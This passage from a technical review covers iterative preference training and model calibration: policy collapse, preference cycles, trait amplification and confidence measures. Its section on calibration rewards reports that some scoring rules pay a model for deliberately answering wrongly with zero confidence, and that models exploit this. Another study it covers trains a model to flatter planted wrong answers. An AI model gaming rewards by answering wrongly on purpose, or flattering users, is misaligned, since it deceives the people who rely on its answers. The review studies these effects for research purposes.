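At ρ = 1, the log-odds of the favourite response grow by 0.3η every round. If the policy starts at 50% and η = 1, it gives the favourite more than 80% in the fifth round and 95% after ten. That probability approaches 100%, although a fifth of people prefer the other response. At ρ = 0.5, with a fixed reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the favourite settles near 65%.

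| ρ | Favourite's final probability, β = 1 | Favourite's final probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | Tends to 100% | Tends to 100% |

At β = 0.1, a common choice, probability concentrates in a few rounds. With ρ = 1, the favourite has 95% of the probability after one round and 99.8% after two. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so a language model should move more slowly than this.

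Chen and colleagues present their mixture as a model of practices like TR-DPO's, but the two differ in the long run. The mixture always contains a share 1 − ρ of the original reference model. TR-DPO averages the policy into a reference model that has already moved, so the original's share shrinks with every update. If TR-DPO averaged log-probabilities with equal weights once a round, the reference model's log-odds in this example would grow without limit by 0.15η a round. This is half the rate at ρ = 1, but the policy would still approach certainty.

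### When the policy collapses onto one response

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. Preferences are strongly transitive if the responses can be ranked so that, for any three, people prefer the highest to the lowest at least as strongly as they prefer the highest to the middle one or the middle one to the lowest. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula always meet this condition.

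At ρ = 1, the probability of the top response tends to 100%, and from some round onwards the policy's entropy falls every time. With ρ below 1 the policy never becomes certain, but after enough rounds the top response's probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\left(\dfrac{\eta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\rho)}\right) - 1}$$

For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the higher response beats responses from the fixed source more often than the lower one does. δ is the smallest of these differences in win rate, multiplied by 1 − λ. The proof also requires that the original reference model never favours a lower-ranked response over a higher-ranked one.

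In the two-response example with β = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the bound is 97.6%, while the true value is almost exactly 100%. With gentler settings, the bound can fall below zero and give no information. It is therefore less useful for estimating how concentrated the policy is than for showing that a smaller β or a larger ρ makes it more concentrated.

The effect of λ, the share of fresh data, is less clear than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues list a larger share of on-policy data among the causes of collapse, and λ appears in the exponent. But δ contains 1 − λ, so the exponent is zero both when all the data is fresh and when none is. In the two-response example, λ has no effect on the final policy. Fresh data matters more when there are at least three responses, because a response's win rate then depends on which others it is compared with.

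### How fresh data changes the winner

Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both of the others, so it is arguably the best response. But if the three appear equally often in the comparisons, B's average win rate is 63% and A's is 53%, because B beats C so often. IPO therefore gives B the highest probability, and collecting more labels for the same mixture would not change this.

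A ranks first if C makes up less than a ninth of the samples. A policy that has learned to avoid C will sample it that rarely. With β = 0.1, a fixed and uniform reference model and only fresh data, one round cuts C's share from a third to under 4%, and A ranks first after the second round. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, but no single distribution does so for all possible preferences.

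DPO's optimum also depends on the sampling distribution unless people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which the preferences for A, B and C do not. So two developers with the same labellers, the same β and unlimited labels can end up with different policies because they collected different mixtures of responses.

Sampling more of the good responses can also reduce variety. Chen and colleagues show that when a few good responses compete with each other and all beat a long tail of bad ones, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps between their probabilities. The policy then favours its top choice more strongly over others that are nearly as good.

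### Preferences that go round in circles

People's preferences can form a cycle even if each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

A loop that trains on its own responses can follow such a cycle. When the policy writes mostly B, the comparisons contain many Bs, so A wins more often and the next policy shifts towards A. Then C starts to win, followed by B. If the compared responses come equally from all three, each wins half of its comparisons, so training doesn't push the policy towards any of them.

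Suppose every majority in the cycle is ½ + m, and that the original reference model and the fixed source both give the three responses equal probability. Chen and colleagues prove that the even split is unstable, and that a policy starting near it keeps oscillating, when

$$\rho^2 + \frac{m^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

The left side is the square of the factor by which a small departure from the even split grows or shrinks each round. If ρ = 1, this square exceeds one for any positive m, η and λ, so the loop is unstable even with very small updates.

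A separate theorem gives a condition for convergence that applies to any preferences, cyclic or not. Let $A$ be the table of preferences with ½ subtracted from every entry, and let $\|A\|$ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If

$$\rho + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\|A\| < 1$$

then the loop converges to the same policy from any start. For the three-way cycle, $\|A\|$ is $\sqrt3\,m$. The table uses m = 0.4, η = 4 (β = 0.25) and ρ = 0.5.

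| On-policy share λ | Left side of the instability condition | Left side of the convergence condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.89 | Oscillates around the even split |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.19 | Returns to the even split after a small disturbance |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.85 | Converges to the even split from any start |

With only fresh data, small departures grow by about 5% a round and complete a cycle in about six rounds. A developer who ran three rounds would see the policy move steadily in one direction and could easily mistake this for progress.

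DPO is less stable than IPO at the same β. Its instability condition has $16m^2$ in place of $m^2$, because DPO converts win rates to Bradley–Terry rewards, and a small change in win rate near 50% changes the reward four times as much. With the settings above, DPO at λ = 0.25 is exactly as unstable as IPO at λ = 1.

The convergence condition is too strict to use for choosing β for a language model. If the developer knows only the number of responses, $K$, the theorem requires $\rho + \eta\lambda(K-1)/4$ to be less than one. For a million possible responses, a fixed reference model and only fresh data, β would have to exceed about 250,000, which would prevent almost all learning. Loops that fail the condition can also converge, as the two-response loop does for every ρ below 1, however small β is.

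### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues also ran their formula on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each prompt. For each pair, they picked one of the five ratings at random and used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. Of 7,497 sets of responses, they kept only the 118 with cyclic preferences and the 4,924 with strongly transitive ones.

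Chen and colleagues ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on each set. In the cyclic cases, raising ρ or the product ηλ made the policy oscillate more on average, though the size of the effect varied widely between cases. In the transitive cases, the same changes drove the final entropy towards zero. The patterns remained in two example cases when they estimated each preference from five simulated labels.

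When they varied η and λ separately, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy in the transitive cases, for both IPO and DPO. The collapse here therefore came from a stronger update, not from fresh data. Their sampling result assumes a long tail of bad responses, and a set of four has little room for one, so larger sets might behave differently. For DPO, oscillation depended mainly on η and λ, and ρ had little effect.

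These simulations iterate a formula and train no language model. The policy is four probabilities, updated exactly. The cycles also come from how Chen and colleagues built the preferences, since one pair might compare correctness and the next verbosity. Labellers who judged overall quality might produce fewer cycles. Even with Chen and colleagues' method, fewer than 2% of the sets were cyclic, so concentration seems to be the more common risk.

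### Traits that grow from round to round

Experiments on trained models support the warning about a reference model that fully follows the policy, but they don't isolate the reference model's effect. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's habits grow stronger when it trains repeatedly on its own outputs. The experiments used DPO on 100 pairs to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote the winning responses and the initial model the losing ones, with 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the trait's strength on a scale up to 100.

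In the continual version, each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and used it as the reference. Scores for optimism and mystical tone rose over the cycles, to an extreme level in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice barely grew. When every cycle instead started from the initial model and used it as the reference, traits mostly stayed level or faded. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

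This experiment always labelled the newer model's output as preferred, however extreme it had become, without anyone comparing the responses. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model, and they accept that real users might stop preferring a trait at some point. The experiment is therefore a good test of how a constant bias in the labels affects a loop, but it can't show how often such a bias arises.

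The two versions also differ in the starting point and the reference model, so either could explain the result. In Chen and colleagues' formula, only the reference model matters, because each round reaches its optimum from any starting point. With a single pass over at most 160 pairs, the starting weights surely matter too. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. An experiment that started from the latest policy but kept the initial model as the reference would help separate the two effects.

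Continuing from the last checkpoint isn't enough to make a trait grow. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained one model to imitate documents it had written, without any losing responses, they found no amplification. Imitation makes a somewhat lossy copy of the previous model, whereas DPO pushes the policy away from the losing responses and so can move it beyond the model that wrote the winning ones. Amplification also appeared when the losing responses came from the model two cycles back, whose scores were often close to the latest model's, so small differences in a consistent direction were enough to cause it.

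Roe and colleagues estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens and found that it rose along with the trait, falling only in runs where the text became incoherent. The models therefore did not collapse onto a few responses. Chen and colleagues' theorems describe a fixed list of responses with a single top response, but thousands of different texts can express superstitious optimism. A developer who monitors only entropy could therefore miss a trait that is becoming dominant. Coherence scores also stayed high in most of the optimism runs, although in one example of amplification the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle.

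### Averaging past policies

A developer can also build the reference model from several earlier policies. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) average the weights of all the policies so far and use the result as the next round's reference model. They learn each policy's share by training the averaged model to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. An entropy term keeps the shares from concentrating on one policy. Without it, a single checkpoint received almost the entire share, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

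Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on prompts from Anthropic HH, with β = 0.1. A reward model labelled new responses after each round, and they flipped some of the labels at random. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in round one, so their first results are identical.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both methods | Previous policy as reference, rounds 2 and 3 | Learned average as reference, rounds 2 and 3 |
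|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0%, 63.9% | 66.1%, 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5%, 59.7% | 62.9%, 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4%, 53.2% | 57.4%, 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7%, 42.8% | 48.5%, 46.4% |

With clean labels, using the previous policy as the reference model did no visible harm over three rounds, though the gains shrank. The decline in round three appeared only with flipped labels. Consistent with the formula, a fully moving reference model carries errors from one round into the next, but a short loop with accurate labels may end before this matters.

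Averaging was ahead by 6.9 points even with clean labels, so protection against accumulated noise, which is Fu and Xue's explanation, can't fully explain its advantage. With 10% of labels flipped, a plain average of past policies reached 63.7%, and rDPO, which corrects the loss for the rate of flipped labels, reached 65.9%. Both beat the ordinary loop's best round. No run combined fresh responses with a fixed SFT reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging is better than keeping the reference model fixed.

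### Choosing the settings together

A fixed reference model is the safer default because β then penalizes distance from the same model in every round. If training stalls and the developer wants to update the reference model, β should rise with the planned number of rounds. In the two-response example, four rounds at β = 0.4 with a new reference model each time move the policy exactly as far as one round at β = 0.1 with a fixed one. This equivalence is only approximate for a language model, but keeping β at 0.1 for all four rounds would allow about four times as much movement in log-odds as raising it to 0.4, which also affects the model's confidence in its answers.

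Mixing in responses from a fixed source is a sensible precaution against cycles, particularly when labellers come from groups with different tastes. It won't fix concentration, which depends much more on β and the reference model. The theory doesn't give a best on-policy share for a real model, but the half-and-half mixture that worked well for Li and Khashabi is a reasonable starting point.

To detect a cycle, labellers should compare the latest policy with every earlier one, not only the previous one. If round two beats round one and round three beats round two, but round one beats round three, the policies form a cycle even though each round appeared to improve on the last. Comparisons with the initial model can also reveal traits that raters tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity or excessive hedging, which Roe and colleagues recommend tracking. If such a trait grows for several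 consecutive rounds, the next round should restart from the initial model and use it as the reference.

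## What preference training does to a model's confidence in its answers

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in three ways. *Answer probability* is the probability the model gives to its answer, for example 92% for option B. *Stated confidence* is a number or phrase it writes beside the answer, such as "Confidence: 9". *Self-evaluation* is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. One round of preference training can change all three, but training can also change one without changing the others, so two studies of the same model using different measures can reach different conclusions about whether it is overconfident.

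### Why exact optimisation sharpens

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the first answer's reward is one higher, which means that 73% of people prefer it. With two answers, the formula for the optimal policy becomes a sum of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

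At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.41 + 2, which gives odds of about 11 to 1, so the policy assigns the first answer a probability of 92%. That is 19 percentage points higher than the share of people who prefer the answer, even though the reward model is exactly right and the optimiser has found the best possible policy.

The table shows the optimal policy's probability for the same answer, which 73% of people prefer, at other settings.

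| β | Reference gives it 1% | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 88% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The policy's probabilities match people's preferences only when β = 1 and the reference model favors neither answer. Halving β raises the probability of the preferred answer from 73% to 88%, and the reference model's existing bias toward that answer raises it to 92%.

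A policy can become sharper and still be calibrated, because the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the weight of new evidence. Suppose the reference model's 60% is calibrated, and the reward gap represents one opinion from someone who picks the right answer 73% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Combining the two correctly gives 80%, which is the policy's probability at β = 1. At β = 0.5 the policy counts that opinion twice, and at β = 0.1 it counts it ten times. If people prefer the answer only for its tone, their preference is not evidence that the answer is right, and the probability should stay at 60%.

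Static and online training have the same optimum, so this argument gives no reason to expect either to sharpen the model more. In practice, they can miss that optimum in different ways. For example, DPO can overshoot it on a pair with a single label because its loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, focus on the reference model's part in this. They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case where the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability and the trained policy almost never gives the other, even though some people prefer it. In the table's top-left entry, for example, 73% of people prefer the response, but the policy gives it a probability of 3%. In the first example, the reference model's lean explains only a small part of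 the gap between the 73% of people who prefer the answer and the policy's 92%, and most of the gap comes from β. At β = 0.1 the reward easily outweighs even a reference probability of 1%, so the policy almost never gives the response that the other 27% prefer.

Lopsided reference models seem to be common. When Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two responses to a prompt from Llama-2-7B, one was often far more probable than the other. They suspect length is a cause, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

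They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises the average of $r - \log\pi$. The optimum is then proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives the answer in the example a probability of exactly 73%. This failed badly on OPT-1.3B, because nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over them. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of next tokens it was choosing between, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. A second version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, it cut the average KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57.

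Matching people's preferences makes sense for questions of taste. On a factual question, however, the share of people who prefer an answer isn't the probability that it is correct, and a user gains little from receiving the less popular answer 27% of the time. It would be better to let the policy give its best answer and train its confidence separately.

### Judges that prefer confident wording

Reward models also favour responses that express high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to the responses in RewardBench. They then compared the rewards that models gave to two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score. The copy with the higher confidence score consistently got the higher reward, even for responses that people had rejected. Tulu-2-DPO-7B,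 a DPO-trained policy used as an implicit reward model, had the same bias.

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They compared plain answers with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one, but all five preferred the plain one. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%.

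A small reward bias toward confident answers can leave a model's stated confidence of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to any response that states high confidence, right or wrong. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of stating high confidence by $e^5$, or about 148. If the starting model stated high confidence for 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the trained policy states it for 99.6% and 99.0%, respectively. The AUROC of its stated confidence falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and temperature scaling can't recover the lost information.

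Leng and colleagues' PPO experiments fit this prediction well. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 71.8% |
| PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% |
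| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% |

In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could directly affect the score. Stated confidence then barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six tests. Ordinary PPO, whose prompts never asked for a score, did much less damage. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but for Llama3-8B the ECE fell in nine of the twelve combinations of test and prompting style, often because accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B, the ECE mostly rose slightly.

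PPO-M and PPO-C are two proposed remedies for overconfidence. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on the winning response in each pair, and the reverse on the losing one. This needs no new labels, but a losing response can still be correct, and PPO-M would then reward the policy for expressing low confidence in a correct answer.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. It removes the confidence score $s$ (rescaled to between 0 and 1), scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards:

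$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores one point above the average $\bar r$ gains 0.8 for stating 90% confidence, and a response one point below it loses 0.8 for stating the same. PPO-C had the lowest ECE in the table, but its reward is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the policy maximises it by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. The comparison with $\bar r$ is also questionable, because reward-model training leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary. Neither remedy improved on the SFT model's AUROC here, so they mostly lowered confidence overall.

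Fein and colleagues tested a correction to reward models' activations. They found the direction that separates hedged answers from plain ones and removed it before each model computed its score. Each model then scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had not. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had masked.

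### Models before and after post-training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence tracked its accuracy less closely after RLHF. Open models now allow similar before-and-after comparisons. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

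ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B in the chat format, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. In each of the three model families, the larger model's increase was at most about half the smaller model's. The models' developers combined several kinds of training, including imitation of written examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from preference training.

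Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They showed each model a question and an answer, placed the answer in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 16 points with self-evaluation, 18 with stated percentages and 27 with phrases such as "very high".

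This suggests that developers could reduce overconfidence simply by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it before asking for a confidence estimate. ECE fell by about 10 points with self-evaluation and 26 with phrases. But the test used all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will lower ECE on such a set. A developer should also check AUROC on the model's real answers before relying on this method.

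Rewarding flattery had surprisingly little effect on answer probabilities. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for wording that sounded certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). After recalibration with a more flexible variant of temperature scaling, the flattering model had a lower ECE than the original (0.042 against 0.060).

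Training was short, and the model had resisted the planted answers in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled before training. The test also measured the probabilities of options A to D on ordinary questions, while the reward depended on agreement and wording. A model could learn to sound certain without changing those probabilities, so the experiment is weak evidence about stated confidence.

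### Online training against an answer key

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) helps separate the two causes, because developers often use it with a program as the judge. For each question, the policy generates a group of responses, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if not. GRPO then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The responses are always newly generated, and confident wording does not affect the reward, so any overconfidence must come from something other than the judge favouring such wording.

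In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for school students, rose from 0.88 to above 0.98. The next table gives averages over five maths tests. Positive calibration error (PCE) is intended to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Confidence measure | Model | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
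|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues describe this as severe degradation, but the evidence is more mixed. ECE fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence because accuracy rose by 11 points. PCE rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. Only AUROC got worse on both measures, so GRPO made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.

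Several of the reported PCE values exceed ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula, so the calculation presumably averages over the overconfident bins alone. The paper's formula for token probability multiplies the probabilities of every token, which would give a number close to zero for a long solution, so a value of 0.98 looks more like an average per token. Such an average measures how fluently the model writes, which isn't the same as its chance of being right.

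Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, avoid this difficulty by measuring only ranking. For each question, they calculate AUROC, which is how often the model gives a correct response a higher average token log-probability than an incorrect one. During GRPO training, accuracy on held-out problems rose steadily while AUROC fell.

They explain this by rewriting GRPO's update as a sum over pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. If $t$ is the right response's average log-probability minus the wrong one's, the update increases the sum of $t$ over all pairs. If $t$ is 3 for one pair and −1 for another, raising the first to 5 improves the objective as much as raising the second to 1, but only the second change corrects a ranking. GRPO can therefore keep improving its objective on easy questions while wrong responses still rank above right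 ones on hard questions. This proves that GRPO doesn't guarantee a better ranking, but not that the ranking must get worse.

Their method, CAPO, replaces $t$ with a curve that flattens once a pair is safely in the right order:

$$-\log\big(1 + e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

CAPO uses a smoothing constant τ of about 0.5. It also ignores correct responses to which the original model assigns very low probability, because they are probably lucky guesses, and incorrect responses to which it assigns very high probability, because they are probably near misses. On the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and its accuracy with CAPO was similar or better. These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective limited how far GRPO could sharpen the policy.

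Ma and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. That is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward. But rewarding only correctness does nothing to preserve variety, and a policy that has learned to concentrate its probability on one response for questions it can solve may do the same for ones it can't.

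### Static and online training compared

Leng and colleagues compared two public models with their SFT versions on CommonsenseQA: a Llama3-8B model trained with PPO and a Tulu-2-7B model trained with static DPO. In both cases, preference training moved stated confidence from a wide range of scores to mostly high ones. This shows that either kind of training can produce overconfidence, but not which produces more, because the pairs differ in starting model, data and loss.

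Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO, static DPO and SFT, each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tests. They measured answer probability on four multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests and self-evaluation on the other three.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AUROC without GSM8K |
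|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GRPO (online) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| DPO (static) | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

GRPO and DPO both improved ECE in Xie and colleagues' experiment, although the paper reports that both made confidence less reliable. DPO's lower AUROC comes entirely from GSM8K, where only about 6% of its answers were wrong, which makes the estimate noisy. On the other six tests, the starting model, GRPO and DPO have the same average AUROC. The experiment gives no good reason to think that online training harms answer calibration more or less than static training does.

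The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of online training either, because GRPO and DPO differ in their loss, learning rate and KL penalty strength as well as in where the responses come from. The losing responses in the DPO pairs were random wrong labels or, for maths and trivia questions, empty strings, which are very different from the near misses that GRPO learns from. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so much of the sharpening may have happened before the comparison began.

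The starting model's confidence reflects that history. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, its average confidence in the least certain tenth of its answers was 94%, but only 55% of them were right. For the next tenth, average confidence was 100% and accuracy was 65%. After SFT, confidence was close to accuracy, at 61% and 58% for the lowest tenth and 76% and 75% for the next.

A cleaner test of how fresh responses affect confidence would reuse the design of Tang and colleagues, who changed only the source of the responses, and measure ECE and AUROC at equal KL divergence. Online training might do more harm to stated confidence, because the policy can start using confident phrases that the reward model overrates, whereas static training learns only from phrases already in the data. Static DPO may do more harm to answer probabilities if it memorises single labels.

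### Rewarding accurate confidence

Where an answer key exists, developers can reward the confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $c$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score, the squared gap between $c$ and the truth, from the reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, pays

$$1-(1-c)^2 \;\text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -c^2 \;\text{ for a wrong one}$$

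If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, where the reward averages $p^2$. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, answering more accurately also always raises the average reward the policy can get. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on types of questions outside its training data.

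*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weight above 1 on the Brier score can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If the weight is $k$ and the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the highest average reward for that answer is $p - k\,p(1-p)$. At $k = 2$, a model with a 25% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.125 for giving its best answer and stating 25% confidence. It gets 0 for giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0%. At this weight, the deliberately wrong answer gets a higher average reward on any question the model has less than an even chance of solving.

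If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model can earn more reward on hard enough questions by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, whatever weight the score is given. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit such rewards on practical datasets. They also designed rules that remove this incentive and penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. One gives a reward of $c$ for a right answer and $c + \log(1-c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer at 99% confidence therefore receives −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. This rule would suit a medical application, where false certainty is worse than excessive doubt.

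Even a safe rule can reduce accuracy, because one reward trains both the answer and the confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Making those responses more likely raises accuracy, but it also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, as usual, and applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

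DCPO's calibration reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence $c$ and a target. The target mixes the answer's own score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with the share of right answers among the eight responses to the same question. DCPO includes this share because, if the target were the answer's own score alone, a model that is right 70% of the time would do best by stating 100%, with an average error of 0.30, against 0.42 for stating 70%. The table gives averages for stated confidence on the five maths tests.

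| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO with one shared reward | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point here. Ma and colleagues emphasise the 2024 AIME, where RLCR's accuracy was 32.8% and GRPO's was 40.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, RLCR solved 26.7% of problems, GRPO 32.0% and DCPO 31.4%. Separate rewards seem better for a developer who can't give up any accuracy, though RLCR already provides most of the improvement in calibration.

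Fresh responses also matter when training confidence. With off-policy training, DCPO's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3% and its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. This is the most direct evidence here that the source of the responses affects calibration, although DCPO is built to improve confidence and is not ordinary preference training. The result makes sense because confidence has to match the current policy's accuracy, while stored responses reflect the accuracy of the model that wrote them.

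### Repairing calibration afterwards

A developer can also leave preference training unchanged and recalibrate the model afterward. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the model's overconfidence to preference collapse carrying over to questions with right answers. They distinguish two regimes by bounds on expected calibration error (ECE). In the calibratable regime, fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field restores calibration without lowering performance. Pushing performance further takes the model into a non-calibratable regime, where a developer has to trade accuracy against calibration. For this regime, the researchers add an ECE penalty to the training loss to keep ECE low.

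The SFT run by Xie and colleagues used a simple version of the same repair and cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. The training examples included the model's own solutions, labelled right or wrong, so it learned directly when to answer "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Training on correct solutions the model had written raised its GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%.

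Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up information. Xie and colleagues had the model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, moving the threshold from 10% to 90% raised the share of questions it looked up only slightly, from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 100%. After SFT, the share ranged from 2% to 84%, and looking up 58% of the questions gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy. However, the training examples came from the same seven tests as the evaluation, so a developer with different questions would need labelled answers to them before trusting the model's confidence after SFT.

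## Whether miscalibration compounds over rounds, and how to correct it

A calibration correction that works after one round of training may no longer work after the next. If every round adds a little overconfidence, the model could end up much worse calibrated than any single round would suggest.

The usual argument that miscalibration compounds over rounds has three steps. The policy generates its high-probability answers most often, so they dominate the new data. The judge tends to prefer them because they sound confident. Training then makes them even more probable, so the next round starts with a more confident policy.

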